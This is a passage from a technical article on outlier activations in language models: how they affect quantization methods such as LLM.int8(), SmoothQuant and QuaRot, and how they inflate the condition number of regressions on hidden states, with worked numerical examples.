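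Some of the paper's measurements are:

| Model | Perplexity | Outlier coordinates | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median outlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq, 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| fairseq, 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq, 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
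| fairseq, 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

The last column refers to the most common outlier in each model. Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of affected layers rises from about 65% to 100% and the share of affected positions from about 35% to 75%. The outliers also grow quickly around this model size, and ordinary 8-bit rounding begins to fail.

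However, different developers built the 6B and 6.7B models using different software, so the models differ in more than size. Within the fairseq family, the change happens somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, a much wider range.

When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same measurements against perplexity instead of size, the shift looked like a smooth exponential curve as perplexity fell. The number of outlier coordinates never decreases as perplexity improves. They conclude that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, and that size is only one factor in this. The percentage of affected layers changes less regularly. It is 64%, 52%, 62% and 100% in the four models with perplexities from 15.9 to 13.3.

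The 6.7B threshold has not held up as a general rule. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) found no outlier dimensions under this definition in any of its 6-billion-parameter variants or its fully trained models. The paper also required a coordinate to qualify in all of 20 random texts. Even with the outlier threshold lowered from 6 to 4.2, so that the 410-million-parameter model would have one outlier, most of the variants had none.

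In a text of 2,048 tokens, about 150,000 values across the network were outliers, but all of them were in just 6 or 7 coordinates, about 0.1% of the hidden state. The paper gives this figure for the 6.7B model, with 6 coordinates, in its introduction and results, but for the 13B model, with at most 7, in another passage. In most of these coordinates, the values are always positive or always negative.

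### Zeroing the outlier coordinates

To test whether the models need these coordinates, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero before the attention projections. They first did this one layer at a time, passing the original attention weights onward so that errors could not build up. On average, the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20%. When they let the changes carry through the whole network, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they zeroed seven random coordinates instead.

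This shows that the model depends on a few huge columns, but not that their values carry much information about the text. Setting a coordinate that is usually near −58 to zero changes the activations much more than setting an ordinary coordinate to zero. A fairer test, which Dettmers and colleagues did not report, would replace each outlier with its average, as Sun and colleagues did for massive activations.

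### Splitting the multiplication

Because the outliers are confined to a few columns, a program can treat those columns separately. For each matrix multiplication XW, LLM.int8() does the following:

1. It scans X and lists every column with at least one value above 6 in magnitude. Call this set O.
2. It multiplies those columns of X by the matching rows of W in 16-bit arithmetic.
3. It rounds the rest to 8 bits, with one scale for each row of X and one for each column of W, multiplies in integers, and converts the result back.
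4. It adds the two products in 16-bit arithmetic.

In symbols, with R for the remaining columns and S for the matrix of combined scales $r_i c_j$,

$$XW \;\approx\; X_O W_O \;+\; S \odot \left(\bar X_R \bar W_R\right).$$

Suppose one token has the values 0.2, −0.3 and 60, and the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.01. The exact product is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.4. Plain 8-bit rounding turns 0.2 into 0, −0.3 into −0.47, and the weight 0.01 into about 0.008, so the result is 0 − 0.47 + 0.47 = 0. LLM.int8() computes 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits. The largest remaining value is 0.3, so the rounding steps for those values are 200 times smaller. Their product is −0.199, which brings the total to 0.401.

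LLM.int8() scans for outliers while the model runs, so no one has to identify them in advance. It processes a whole column in 16 bits even if only one token has a large value there, so it also handles massive activations. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, it processed at most seven columns in 16 bits, which increased memory use by about 0.1%.

Dettmers and colleagues measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text:

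| Method | 125M | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32-bit) | 25.65 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit absmax, scales per row of X and column of W | 35.84 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Plain 8-bit absmax quantization makes the 13B model predict worse than the 6.7B model, and LLM.int8() removes the entire loss of accuracy. The last two rows differ only in the split, so the outlier columns must account for nearly all of that loss at 13B. The smallest model also does very badly with a single scale, even though it has only two outlier dimensions.

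Shifting the grid so it can be asymmetric around zero also helps, because most outliers are one-sided. With this change and finer scales, but without the split, the 13B model reached 13.47.

The main drawback of LLM.int8() is speed. Xiao and colleagues ran OPT-13B on a batch of 256-token texts in 153 milliseconds with 16-bit arithmetic and 237 milliseconds with LLM.int8(). Dettmers and colleagues found that the method sped up only the largest matrix multiplications. In their benchmarks, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM ran about 6% slower with LLM.int8() than in 16 bits when processing one text at a time on the same hardware.

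### Range and variance

Dettmers and colleagues' results concern the range of activation values, and they did not fit any regression. The condition number of a covariance matrix depends on variances and correlations instead. For example, a coordinate that equals −58 at every token would make an 8-bit grid too coarse for the other values, but it would have zero variance.

The data in LLM.int8() suggest that real outliers vary. In the 13B model, the middle half of the most common outlier's values lies between −63 and −45. If the distribution is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 13, whereas ordinary coordinates seldom exceed 3.5 in magnitude. The analysis tracks each coordinate across all layers, so the spread within one layer could be smaller.

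A check by Chen and colleagues comes closer to what a regression depends on. They took the layer with the highest peak in each of eight models and rounded its hidden states to 8 bits in two ways. The first used the largest value to set the scale, and the second cut off the largest 0.1% of values to get a finer grid. For most models with medium or high peaks, cutting off the largest values lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 10–14 decibels to 0.2–0.4, which means that the sum of squares of the error was more than 90% of that of the original values. The finer grid adds little error, so nearly all of the original sum of squares must come from the 0.1% of values that they cut off. The diagonal of the second-moment matrix consists of averages of these squares, so a few entries of X dominate it in these models.

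### Rescaling and rotating

Later methods change the activations so that no column needs special treatment. SmoothQuant divides each column of X by a constant and multiplies the matching row of W by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged:

$$XW = \left(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\right)\left(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\right), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

The exponent α determines how much of the imbalance moves from the activations to the weights. With α = 1, all columns of X have the same maximum, but the weights then have outliers. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for the OPT models. For example, if one column's maximum is 60 and another's is 3, and the matching weights have equal maxima, α = 0.5 reduces the ratio between the columns from 20 to about 4.5. On OPT-175B, the average accuracy on seven tests was 66.9% in 16 bits, 35.5% with plain 8-bit rounding,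 66.7% with LLM.int8() and 66.8% with the fastest version of SmoothQuant. That version took 112 milliseconds in the OPT-13B timing test.

A ratio of 4.5 is acceptable in 8 bits but often not in 4 bits, where the levels run only from −7 to 7. An outlier of 60 makes the step 8.6, so every value smaller than 4.3 in magnitude, including nearly all ordinary ones, rounds to zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore rotates the hidden state. It multiplies X by a Hadamard matrix Q, whose entries all have the same size, $1/\sqrt d$, and differ only in sign. With 4,096 coordinates, a value of 60 in one coordinate contributes plus or minus 0.94 to every coordinate after the rotation. QuaRot also applies the inverse rotation to the weights, and since $XQ\,Q^\top W = XW$, the output stays the same. RMSNorm does not interfere, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length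 and QuaRot first moves the learned gains into the weights.

With everything in Llama-2 7B in 4 bits, SmoothQuant had a perplexity of 83.12, compared with 5.47 for the 16-bit model. QuaRot had a perplexity of 8.37 with equally simple rounding of the weights, and 6.10 with GPTQ, which rounds them more carefully.

In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations on the same model, quantised to 4 bits, and average accuracy varied by up to 13 points. They therefore train the rotation to minimise the loss of the quantised model, keeping the weights fixed. With a trained rotation, 4-bit Llama-2 7B had an average accuracy of 64.0%, which was 25 points higher than with SmoothQuant and close to the 66.9% it had in 16 bits. Even a random rotation lowered the kurtosis of the activations from above 200 in many layers to about 3 in every layer.

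Rotated activations are easy to round, but a regression on them is as ill-conditioned as before, whereas SmoothQuant's rescaling generally changes the condition number.

Another option is to prevent the outliers from forming during training. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, trained BERT with a modified softmax that lets attention heads assign weights of exactly zero. The largest activation fell from 735 to 20. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits raised the standard model's perplexity from 4.49 to 1,294, but the modified model's only from 4.41 to 4.55.

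### Methods in 2025 and 2026

For 8 bits, engineers increasingly have a simpler option, the floating-point format FP8. Its levels are close together near zero and far apart for large numbers. In a version with two fraction bits, 0.1 becomes about 0.094, even if the same row contains a 60. Dettmers and colleagues expected FP8 to work better than 8-bit integers, but GPUs did not support it in 2022. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) finds that FP8 weights and activations cause essentially no loss of accuracy, while 8-bit integers reduce accuracy by 1 to 3% per task on average.

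LLM Compressor, an open-source toolkit for preparing models to run on the vLLM inference software, offers several of these methods. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* lists FP8, SmoothQuant and SpinQuant-style rotations among the toolkit's algorithms, but not LLM.int8(). This is only one toolkit, and Dettmers released LLM.int8() through another library, bitsandbytes. LLM Compressor added the rotations in August 2025 (Sikka, Sayers and colleagues, *LLM Compressor 0.7.0 release recap*, 2025), and version 0.9.0 extended them to more of the attention computation (Red Hat, *LLM Compressor 0.9.0*, 2026).

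Most recent research is on 4-bit quantization, where the best rotation for the weights can be a poor one for the activations. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) chooses a rotation by minimising the fourth powers of the rotated weights, without running any text through the model. It beats SpinQuant when only the weights are in 4 bits, but does worse when the activations are too. *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization* (2025) computes its rotations directly instead of training them. It first rotates pairs of coordinates to spread out the massive activations, then evens out the ordinary outliers. *Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization* (2026) combines rotation with learned column scales, but tests this only on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

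*OSC* (2026) also separates the outlier columns, but for 4-bit weights and activations. It reports that in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, the same few columns hold large values at every token, which makes such a split possible.

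## How a few large coordinates inflate the condition number

The condition number of a covariance matrix is at least the largest coordinate variance divided by the smallest, so one outlier dimension is enough to make it very large. In the hidden states of many models, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. The resulting large top eigenvalue can cause numerical problems in solving a regression, but it doesn't make the fitted coefficients statistically uncertain. That uncertainty comes from very small eigenvalues, which an oversized column does not create.

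### The variance-ratio bound

Let C be a covariance matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ and unit eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$. The variance of coordinate j is the j-th diagonal entry of C. Writing C in terms of its eigenvectors gives

$$C_{jj} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, v_{ij}^2,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the j-th entry of $v_i$. The squares $v_{1j}^2, \dots, v_{dj}^2$ add up to 1, because the eigenvectors are orthogonal and have unit length. Each variance is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it cannot be above the largest or below the smallest. Applying this to the coordinates with the largest and smallest variance gives

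$$\kappa(C) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d} \;\ge\; \frac{\max_j C_{jj}}{\min_j C_{jj}}.$$

The same argument works for the second-moment matrix, with mean squares in place of variances. Taking the square root of both sides gives the corresponding result for X itself.

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, C is diagonal, its eigenvalues are the variances, and the bound is exact. Correlation can only raise the condition number. Coordinates a and b from the earlier example both have variance 1, so the bound is 1, but their correlation of 0.9 makes the condition number 19.

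### One outlier beside two ordinary coordinates

Now add a coordinate c with variance 1,000,000, uncorrelated with a and b:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1{,}000{,}000 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose coordinates a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, while a third coordinate, uncorrelated with both, has variance 1,000,000. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1,000,000, 1.9 and 0.1, so its condition number is 10 million. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest gives a lower bound of only 1 million. The remaining factor of 10 comes from the correlation between a and b, which makes the smallest eigenvalue a tenth of the smallest variance.

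Dividing c by 1,000 would give it variance 1, and the eigenvalues would be 1.9, 1 and 0.1. The condition number would then be 19, the same as for a and b alone. The correlation between a and b therefore accounts for a factor of 19 in the original condition number, and the scale of c accounts for the rest. Without the rescaling, PC1 is the axis of c and has 99.9998% of the variance.

### A constant offset

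An outlier dimension can be large because its mean is far from zero, because it varies a lot, or both. Let m be the vector of coordinate means. The second-moment matrix is then

$$S = C + m m^\top .$$

The added term has rank one, so it stretches the cloud only along the direction m. The top eigenvalue of S is at least $\lVert m \rVert^2$, however little the coordinates vary. Subtracting the mean of each column removes the term.

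The most common outlier in LLM.int8()'s 13B model has a mean of roughly −58 and a standard deviation of roughly 13, so its mean square is about 3,364 + 169 = 3,533. Centring removes the squared mean and leaves the variance of 169, a 21-fold reduction, but this is still large compared with an ordinary coordinate's variance of about 1.

### Large values at a few tokens

Suppose instead that a coordinate equals A at a fraction p of the tokens and 0 at all others. Its mean is pA and its mean square is pA², so its variance is

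$$pA^2 - p^2A^2 = p(1-p)A^2 .$$

If a coordinate equals $A = 1{,}000$ at the first token of every 1,024-token text and 0 elsewhere, its variance is about 976. Centring subtracts only $p^2A^2 \approx 0.95$ from its mean square, where $p = 1/1{,}024$ is the fraction of tokens that come first in a text. Dropping the first tokens removes all of the variance.

Usually several coordinates spike at the same tokens. Let $m_1$ and $C_1$ be the mean and covariance of the hidden states at those tokens, and $m_0$ and $C_0$ the same for all other tokens. Then

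$$C = (1-p)\,C_0 + p\,C_1 + p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)(m_1-m_0)^\top .$$

The last term again has rank one, so it creates only one very large eigenvalue even if two or more coordinates spike together. The $C_1$ term matters much less because the spikes hardly vary. For the largest first-token activation in LLaMA2-7B, this variation contributes only 0.3% as much as the average size.

If X is not centred, a single row can make the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ very large. That eigenvalue is the maximum of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ over unit vectors v, and taking v along the first token's hidden state $x_0$ shows that it is at least $\lVert x_0 \rVert^2$. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that X must have a dominant singular value when the first token's norm exceeds the others. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's largest activation alone gives it a squared norm of at least 6.5 million.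 An ordinary token with 4,096 values of about 0.5 has a squared norm of about 1,000, so the first token's squared norm is larger than that of 6,000 ordinary tokens combined. In the six models tested, the concentration of the singular values, the attention sinks and the jump in the first token's norm all begin at the same layer, which is fixed for each model.

The formula also predicts that the spikes should matter less in longer texts, since p is smaller. If B is the total variance of the ordinary tokens, the share of PC1 satisfies approximately

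$$\frac{w_1}{1-w_1} \approx \frac{p\,\lVert m_1-m_0 \rVert^2}{B}.$$

Making the texts four times as long should therefore divide the left side by four. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 87.6% of the variance in texts of 128 tokens, 66.6% in texts of 512 and 33.0% in texts of 2,049. The left side is then 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, so it falls by factors of 3.5 and 4.1, against the predicted 4. The same model and layer can thus have a condition number several times larger on short texts than on long ones.

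### Rotations

A rotation replaces each hidden state x by $Q^\top x$, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, and the covariance becomes $Q^\top C Q$. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then

$$(Q^\top C Q)(Q^\top v) = Q^\top C v = \lambda\, Q^\top v ,$$

so $Q^\top v$ is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. Every eigenvalue stays the same, and so does the condition number.

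Rotation does change the variances of the individual coordinates. For example, a rotation of a, b and c can give each new coordinate a third of c's variance. All three then have a variance of about 333,334, and none looks like an outlier. The variance-ratio bound drops to almost exactly 1, but the condition number is still 10 million. The ill-conditioning now comes from the correlations, which are all within a few millionths of +1 or −1.

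### Measured spectra of the residual stream

Delisle and Tan recorded the output of the middle layer of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama-3.1 models, two Gemma-2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They ran the models on five million tokens of Wikipedia articles, in texts of at most 128 tokens, and subtracted the mean activation. The first principal component accounted for 70% (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, it accounted for 4 to 5% at every layer.

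These shares give a lower bound on the condition number. If the total variance is T, the d − 1 eigenvalues of the bulk add up to $(1-w_1)T$, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed their average. Hence

$$\kappa(C) \;\ge\; (d-1)\,\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}.$$

The table shows the results of applying this to a smaller sample of about 10,000 tokens per model. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 on that sample with and without the first token of each text.

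| Model | d | PC1 share, all tokens | κ is at least | PC1 share, first token dropped | κ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.7% | 22,000 | 3.9% | 31 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 92.4% | 9,300 | 88.2% | 5,700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 95.7% | 45,000 | 91.6% | 22,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 96.6% | 120,000 | 2.9% | 120 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 76.5% | 7,500 | 66.7% | 4,600 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99.87% | 2,800,000 | 99.68% | 1,100,000 |

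In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance. Kaul and colleagues found coordinates in a larger version of GPT-2 that stand out at every position, but the PC1 measurement subtracts the mean, so a coordinate that is large and nearly constant would not show up. Consistent with this explanation, *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, describes two outlier dimensions in GPT-2 small, one positive and one negative, that are highly consistent across tokens and layers.

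Dropping the first token does not always work, however. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special marker at the start of each text, and the spike occurs at that marker. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without the marker, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share fell to 14.9% only when they also excluded the tokenizer's special tokens.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, other tokens must carry spikes too, because about 1.9% of its tokens, or about three for every two texts, have a very large norm. Selecting tokens by norm can work where selecting by position fails. In Qwen3-8B, removing the tokens whose norm was more than five times the median (0.8% of all tokens) reduced PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result, so the spiking tokens are clearly separate from the others in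 norm.

PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% in the embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays near 90% through the middle of the network and falls to 45% at layer 10. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93% at the middle layer and 11% at the last. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) compared six models and found that the layer where variance concentrates in a few directions differs between model families. It is the final layer in GPT-2 models and the middle layer in Qwen models. In both Qwen and Pythia models, the variance is widely spread at the final layer. The paper measures this spread by the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which is 1 when one direction carries all the variance and $d$ when all directions carry the same amount. At the final layer of the Pythia and Qwen models,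 the ratio was between 23 and 113.

Belrose and colleagues saw the onset in Pythia 12B while they were developing the tuned lens. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix from then on. To compare the covariance matrices A and B of two layers, they used

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle A, B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This number is close to 1 whenever the same few huge entries dominate both matrices. Suppose, for example, that a and b have correlation 0.9 at one layer and −0.9 at another. The similarity of the two covariance matrices is 0.10. If c is present at both layers, it rises to 1 up to the eleventh decimal place. With the two outlier dimensions removed, Belrose and colleagues could see that the covariance of Pythia 12B drifts smoothly from layer to layer.

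Because of the drift, their fitted maps did worse at layers whose covariance matrices differed more from that of the layer where they were trained (rank correlation −0.78). Moving a map from a layer with the outliers to one without them did more damage than the reverse.

### Why some measurements find no dominant direction

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two principal components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where activations reach about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B, reaching that share took hundreds of components, whereas Delisle and Tan found that PC1 alone explains 97% of the variance in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. But the largest activation that *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports for Llama-3-8B is only 30 to 40, which suggests that its sample did not include the tokens with spikes. When Delisle and Tan left those tokens out,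 the PC1 share fell to about 3%.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance of individual coordinates in centred hidden states from 100 prompts. The largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17% across models, and the top five together held about 19%. The paper calls this concentration moderate, but it is still large for a regression. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate with 9% of the total variance has almost 370 times the average variance, so the condition number of the covariance matrix is at least that large.

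The bulk also adds to the condition number. Conjecture ran about 10,000 texts through GPT-2 small and found that the eigenvalues of the residual-stream covariance fall off roughly as a power law. If the i-th eigenvalue were proportional to 1/i, a model with 768 coordinates would have a condition number of 768 without any outlier. Delisle and Tan's figures for Llama-3.1-8B also suggest an uneven bulk. The 64 components after PC1 hold 31% of the remaining variance, so their average variance is about 28 times that of the other 4,031. The lower bounds in the table above assume a flat bulk, so the true condition numbers are probably much higher.

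### Measured spectra of layer inputs

Regressions in model compression use a different matrix, normally the uncentred second-moment matrix of an individual linear layer's inputs. Li (2026), in *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*, computed 96 such matrices from two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 128 texts of 2,048 tokens each and covering four kinds of input at eight layers per model. Two kinds are normalised copies of the hidden state, which go into the attention and MLP sub-layers. The other two are computed inside those sub-layers and are never part of the residual stream.

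The largest eigenvalue was 1,000 to 100,000 times the median eigenvalue, and Li reports condition numbers of about 10,000 to 1,000,000. The median condition number for each kind of input in each model was between 9,300 and 70,000. But Li calculated these figures after damping, which adds 1% of the average diagonal entry to every diagonal entry, as GPTQ does by default.

Damping puts a ceiling on the result. Let s be the top eigenvalue's share of the sum of all the eigenvalues. The constant that damping adds is $\delta = 0.01 \sum_i \lambda_i / d$, so

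$$\frac{\lambda_1+\delta}{\lambda_d+\delta} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\lambda_1}{\delta} \;=\; 1 + 100\,d\,s .$$

With 4,096 coordinates, the damped condition number cannot exceed about 410,000, whatever the activations. With 14,336, the largest size in Li's sample, the limit is about 1.4 million. The upper end of Li's range therefore partly reflects the damping constant. Without damping, 18 of the 96 matrices had condition numbers of at least 10¹².

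The formula also gives the top eigenvalue's minimum share of the total for a given condition number. The attention inputs in Qwen3-8B have a median damped condition number of 68,000, which requires the top eigenvalue to be at least 17% of the total. The MLP inputs in Llama-3.1-8B have a median of 9,300, which requires only 2.3%.

Li measured normalised inputs, so those numbers are not directly comparable with the PC1 shares of the residual stream. RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, apart from the learned gains. A first token that outweighs thousands of others in the raw stream then counts as much as any other token, or about 0.05% of the sum of squares in a text of 2,048 tokens. Final normalisation had a similar effect in Pythia-160M, where it cut PC1's share from 64% to 6%. Normalisation does not remove a coordinate that is large at most tokens, and without centring, constant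 offsets remain too. Such coordinates and offsets probably account for much of the top eigenvalue that Li measured.

### A huge top eigenvalue and a tiny bottom one

A condition number of 10 million can come from an unusually large $\lambda_1$ or an unusually small $\lambda_d$, and the two have different consequences. Suppose that the target is a linear function of the hidden state plus independent noise with variance σ². Then the standard error of the fitted coefficients along eigenvector $v_i$ is

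$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\lambda_i}} .$$

More variance along a direction makes the coefficient along it more precise. A large $\lambda_1$ therefore does no statistical harm, while a small $\lambda_d$ makes one combination of coefficients very uncertain. With 10,000 tokens and σ = 1, the three-coordinate example and two variations on it compare as follows:

| Data | Eigenvalues | Condition number | Standard error along the thinnest direction |
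|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, correlation 0.9 | 1.9, 0.1 | 19 | 0.032 |
| a, b and the outlier c | 1,000,000, 1.9, 0.1 | 10 million | 0.032 |
| a and b, correlation 0.9999998 | 2, 0.0000002 | 10 million | 22 |

Adding c raises the condition number by a factor of more than 500,000 but does not change the uncertainty in the coefficients of a and b. Making a and b almost identical instead gives the same condition number but makes that uncertainty 700 times as large.

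Making a column larger can never shrink the smallest eigenvalue. Let D be a diagonal matrix that multiplies some columns of X by factors of 1 or more, so that C becomes DCD. For any unit vector v,

$$v^\top D C D\, v \;\ge\; \lambda_d \lVert Dv \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lambda_d ,$$

and so no direction has less variance than $\lambda_d$ after the rescaling.

The fitted values do not change either. If W is the least-squares solution for X, then $D^{-1}W$ is the solution for XD, and

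$$(XD)(D^{-1}W) = XW .$$

This holds for any D with no zeros on its diagonal. Dividing c by 1,000 makes its coefficient 1,000 times as large and lowers the condition number from 10 million to 19, but every prediction stays the same. The argument requires exact arithmetic, a fully solved problem and no penalty on the coefficients. The scale of an outlier can therefore do harm only when the computer rounds, an iterative method stops before it has converged, or a ridge penalty applies equally to coefficients in different units.

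Outliers cannot be the main reason that 18 of Li's matrices are numerically singular. The largest eigenvalue in Li's data is at most about 100,000 times the median, so most of a 10¹² ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues must come from eigenvalues below the median. Coordinates that hardly vary are one possible source of these small eigenvalues, and Li mentions nearly dead inputs to the attention sub-layer in Llama's first layer. Such a coordinate has a very uncertain coefficient in its original units, but dividing the column by its standard deviation solves the problem, as it does for an outlier. Rescaling does not help when two coordinates are nearly copies of each other, because the data contain too little information to separate their effects.

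## What goes wrong when the regression is solved: rounding and slow convergence

Direct least-squares solvers usually handle an outlier well if it stays in one coordinate, but in 32-bit arithmetic a common default setting can make them discard every direction except the outlier. Gradient descent on raw activations may need millions of steps to fit the ordinary coordinates.

### Number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of binary digits. The exponent sets the range of the format, and the digits set its precision.

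| Format | Largest relative rounding error | Largest number | Condition number at which all digits may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.0005 | 65,504 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 256 |
| float32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column is one divided by the rounding error. Solving the regression can multiply a relative error by the condition number, so if the condition number reaches this value, rounding alone could make the error in the coefficients as large as the coefficients themselves.

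Language models often run in float16 or bfloat16, so researchers usually receive the activations in one of these formats. The largest activations exceed float16's maximum of 65,504. Chen and colleagues recorded a peak of 696,320 in Gemma 3, more than ten times that limit. Squares overflow much sooner. Since 256² is 65,536, $X^\top X$ overflows in float16 if X contains even one value of magnitude 256 or more.

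Bfloat16 has enough range but low precision. Near the recorded peak of 696,320, the values it can represent are 4,096 apart. The peak is exactly 170 times 4,096, which suggests that the survey ran the model in this format. Near 1,000 the values are 4 apart, so a coordinate like c, with a standard deviation of 1,000, picks up rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 1, which is as large as the whole variation of a or b.

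Rounding errors do little harm while they stay in column c, where they are about 0.1% of the values. But if a rotation spreads c over all three columns before the rounding, every column holds values in the hundreds and picks up errors with a variance of roughly 0.3 to 1.3. These errors hide the direction with the smallest variance, which is only 0.1. Converting the numbers to float64 afterwards does not recover it.

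Some conversion is necessary in any case, because the pseudo-inverse function in the machine-learning library PyTorch accepts only 32-bit and 64-bit numbers (PyTorch, *torch.linalg.pinv*).

### Normal equations, QR and SVD

A direct solver can work on $X^\top X$ or on $X$ itself. The fastest method forms $G = X^\top X$ and uses the Cholesky factorisation, which writes $G$ as $LL^\top$ with $L$ lower triangular. Solving two triangular systems then gives the coefficients. The QR factorisation works on $X$ and takes about twice as much arithmetic when there are many more tokens than coordinates. The singular value decomposition (SVD) takes more arithmetic still, but it also gives the extent of the data along each direction.

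In the three-coordinate example, the condition number is about 3,162 for X and 10 million for $X^\top X$. Multiplying each by the float32 rounding error gives the standard estimate of how wrong the coefficients could be. The estimate is 0.02% for QR and the SVD, which work on X directly, and 60% for the normal equations, which use $X^\top X$. If c had a standard deviation of 1,300 instead of 1,000, the estimate for the normal equations would reach 100%.

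QR does not escape the squared condition number completely. Its error has a second term,

$$\epsilon\,\kappa(X)^2\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

where ε is the rounding error and r is the residual, the part of the target that the fit leaves unexplained. Probes seldom fit perfectly, so r is seldom small. If the true coefficients in the example are 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, and the noise has variance 1, this term comes to about 0.04%, which is still harmless.

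Researchers still often use the normal equations because they save memory. A million tokens with 4,096 coordinates take up 16 gigabytes in float32. The matrix $X^\top X$ takes up only 134 megabytes, even in float64, and a program can build it up batch by batch, discarding each batch afterward. If the program converts each batch to float64 before multiplying, every product is exact, because two 24-digit binary numbers have a product of at most 48 digits and float64 keeps 53. Only the sums then need rounding, and the 60% error falls to about one part in a billion.

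### Why Cholesky tolerates one oversized column

The 60% is also far too pessimistic for this particular matrix. In a short technical note, Demmel (1989), in *On Floating Point Errors in Cholesky*, showed that the condition number of G is the wrong one to use. Write

$$G = D A D,$$

where D is diagonal and holds the square roots of the diagonal entries of G. The matrix A then has ones on its diagonal. If the columns of X have mean zero, A is the correlation matrix. Demmel proved that the computed solution $\hat w$ satisfies

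$$\frac{\lVert D(\hat w - w)\rVert}{\lVert D\hat w\rVert} \;\le\; c_d\,\epsilon\,\kappa(A),$$

where $c_d$ is a constant that grows roughly as 3d². In the example κ(A) is 19. Leaving out the constant, the estimate is one part in a million in float32.

One can see the reason in the algorithm. Cholesky computes each diagonal entry of L from

$$L_{ii}^2 = G_{ii} - \sum_{k<i} L_{ik}^2 ,$$

and the sum it subtracts can never exceed $G_{ii}$ itself. Suppose that c comes first and has a correlation of 0.3 with a, so that their covariance is 300. The algorithm divides 300 by 1,000, squares the result and subtracts 0.09 from a's variance of 1. It never subtracts anything of the size of a million from anything of the size of 1.

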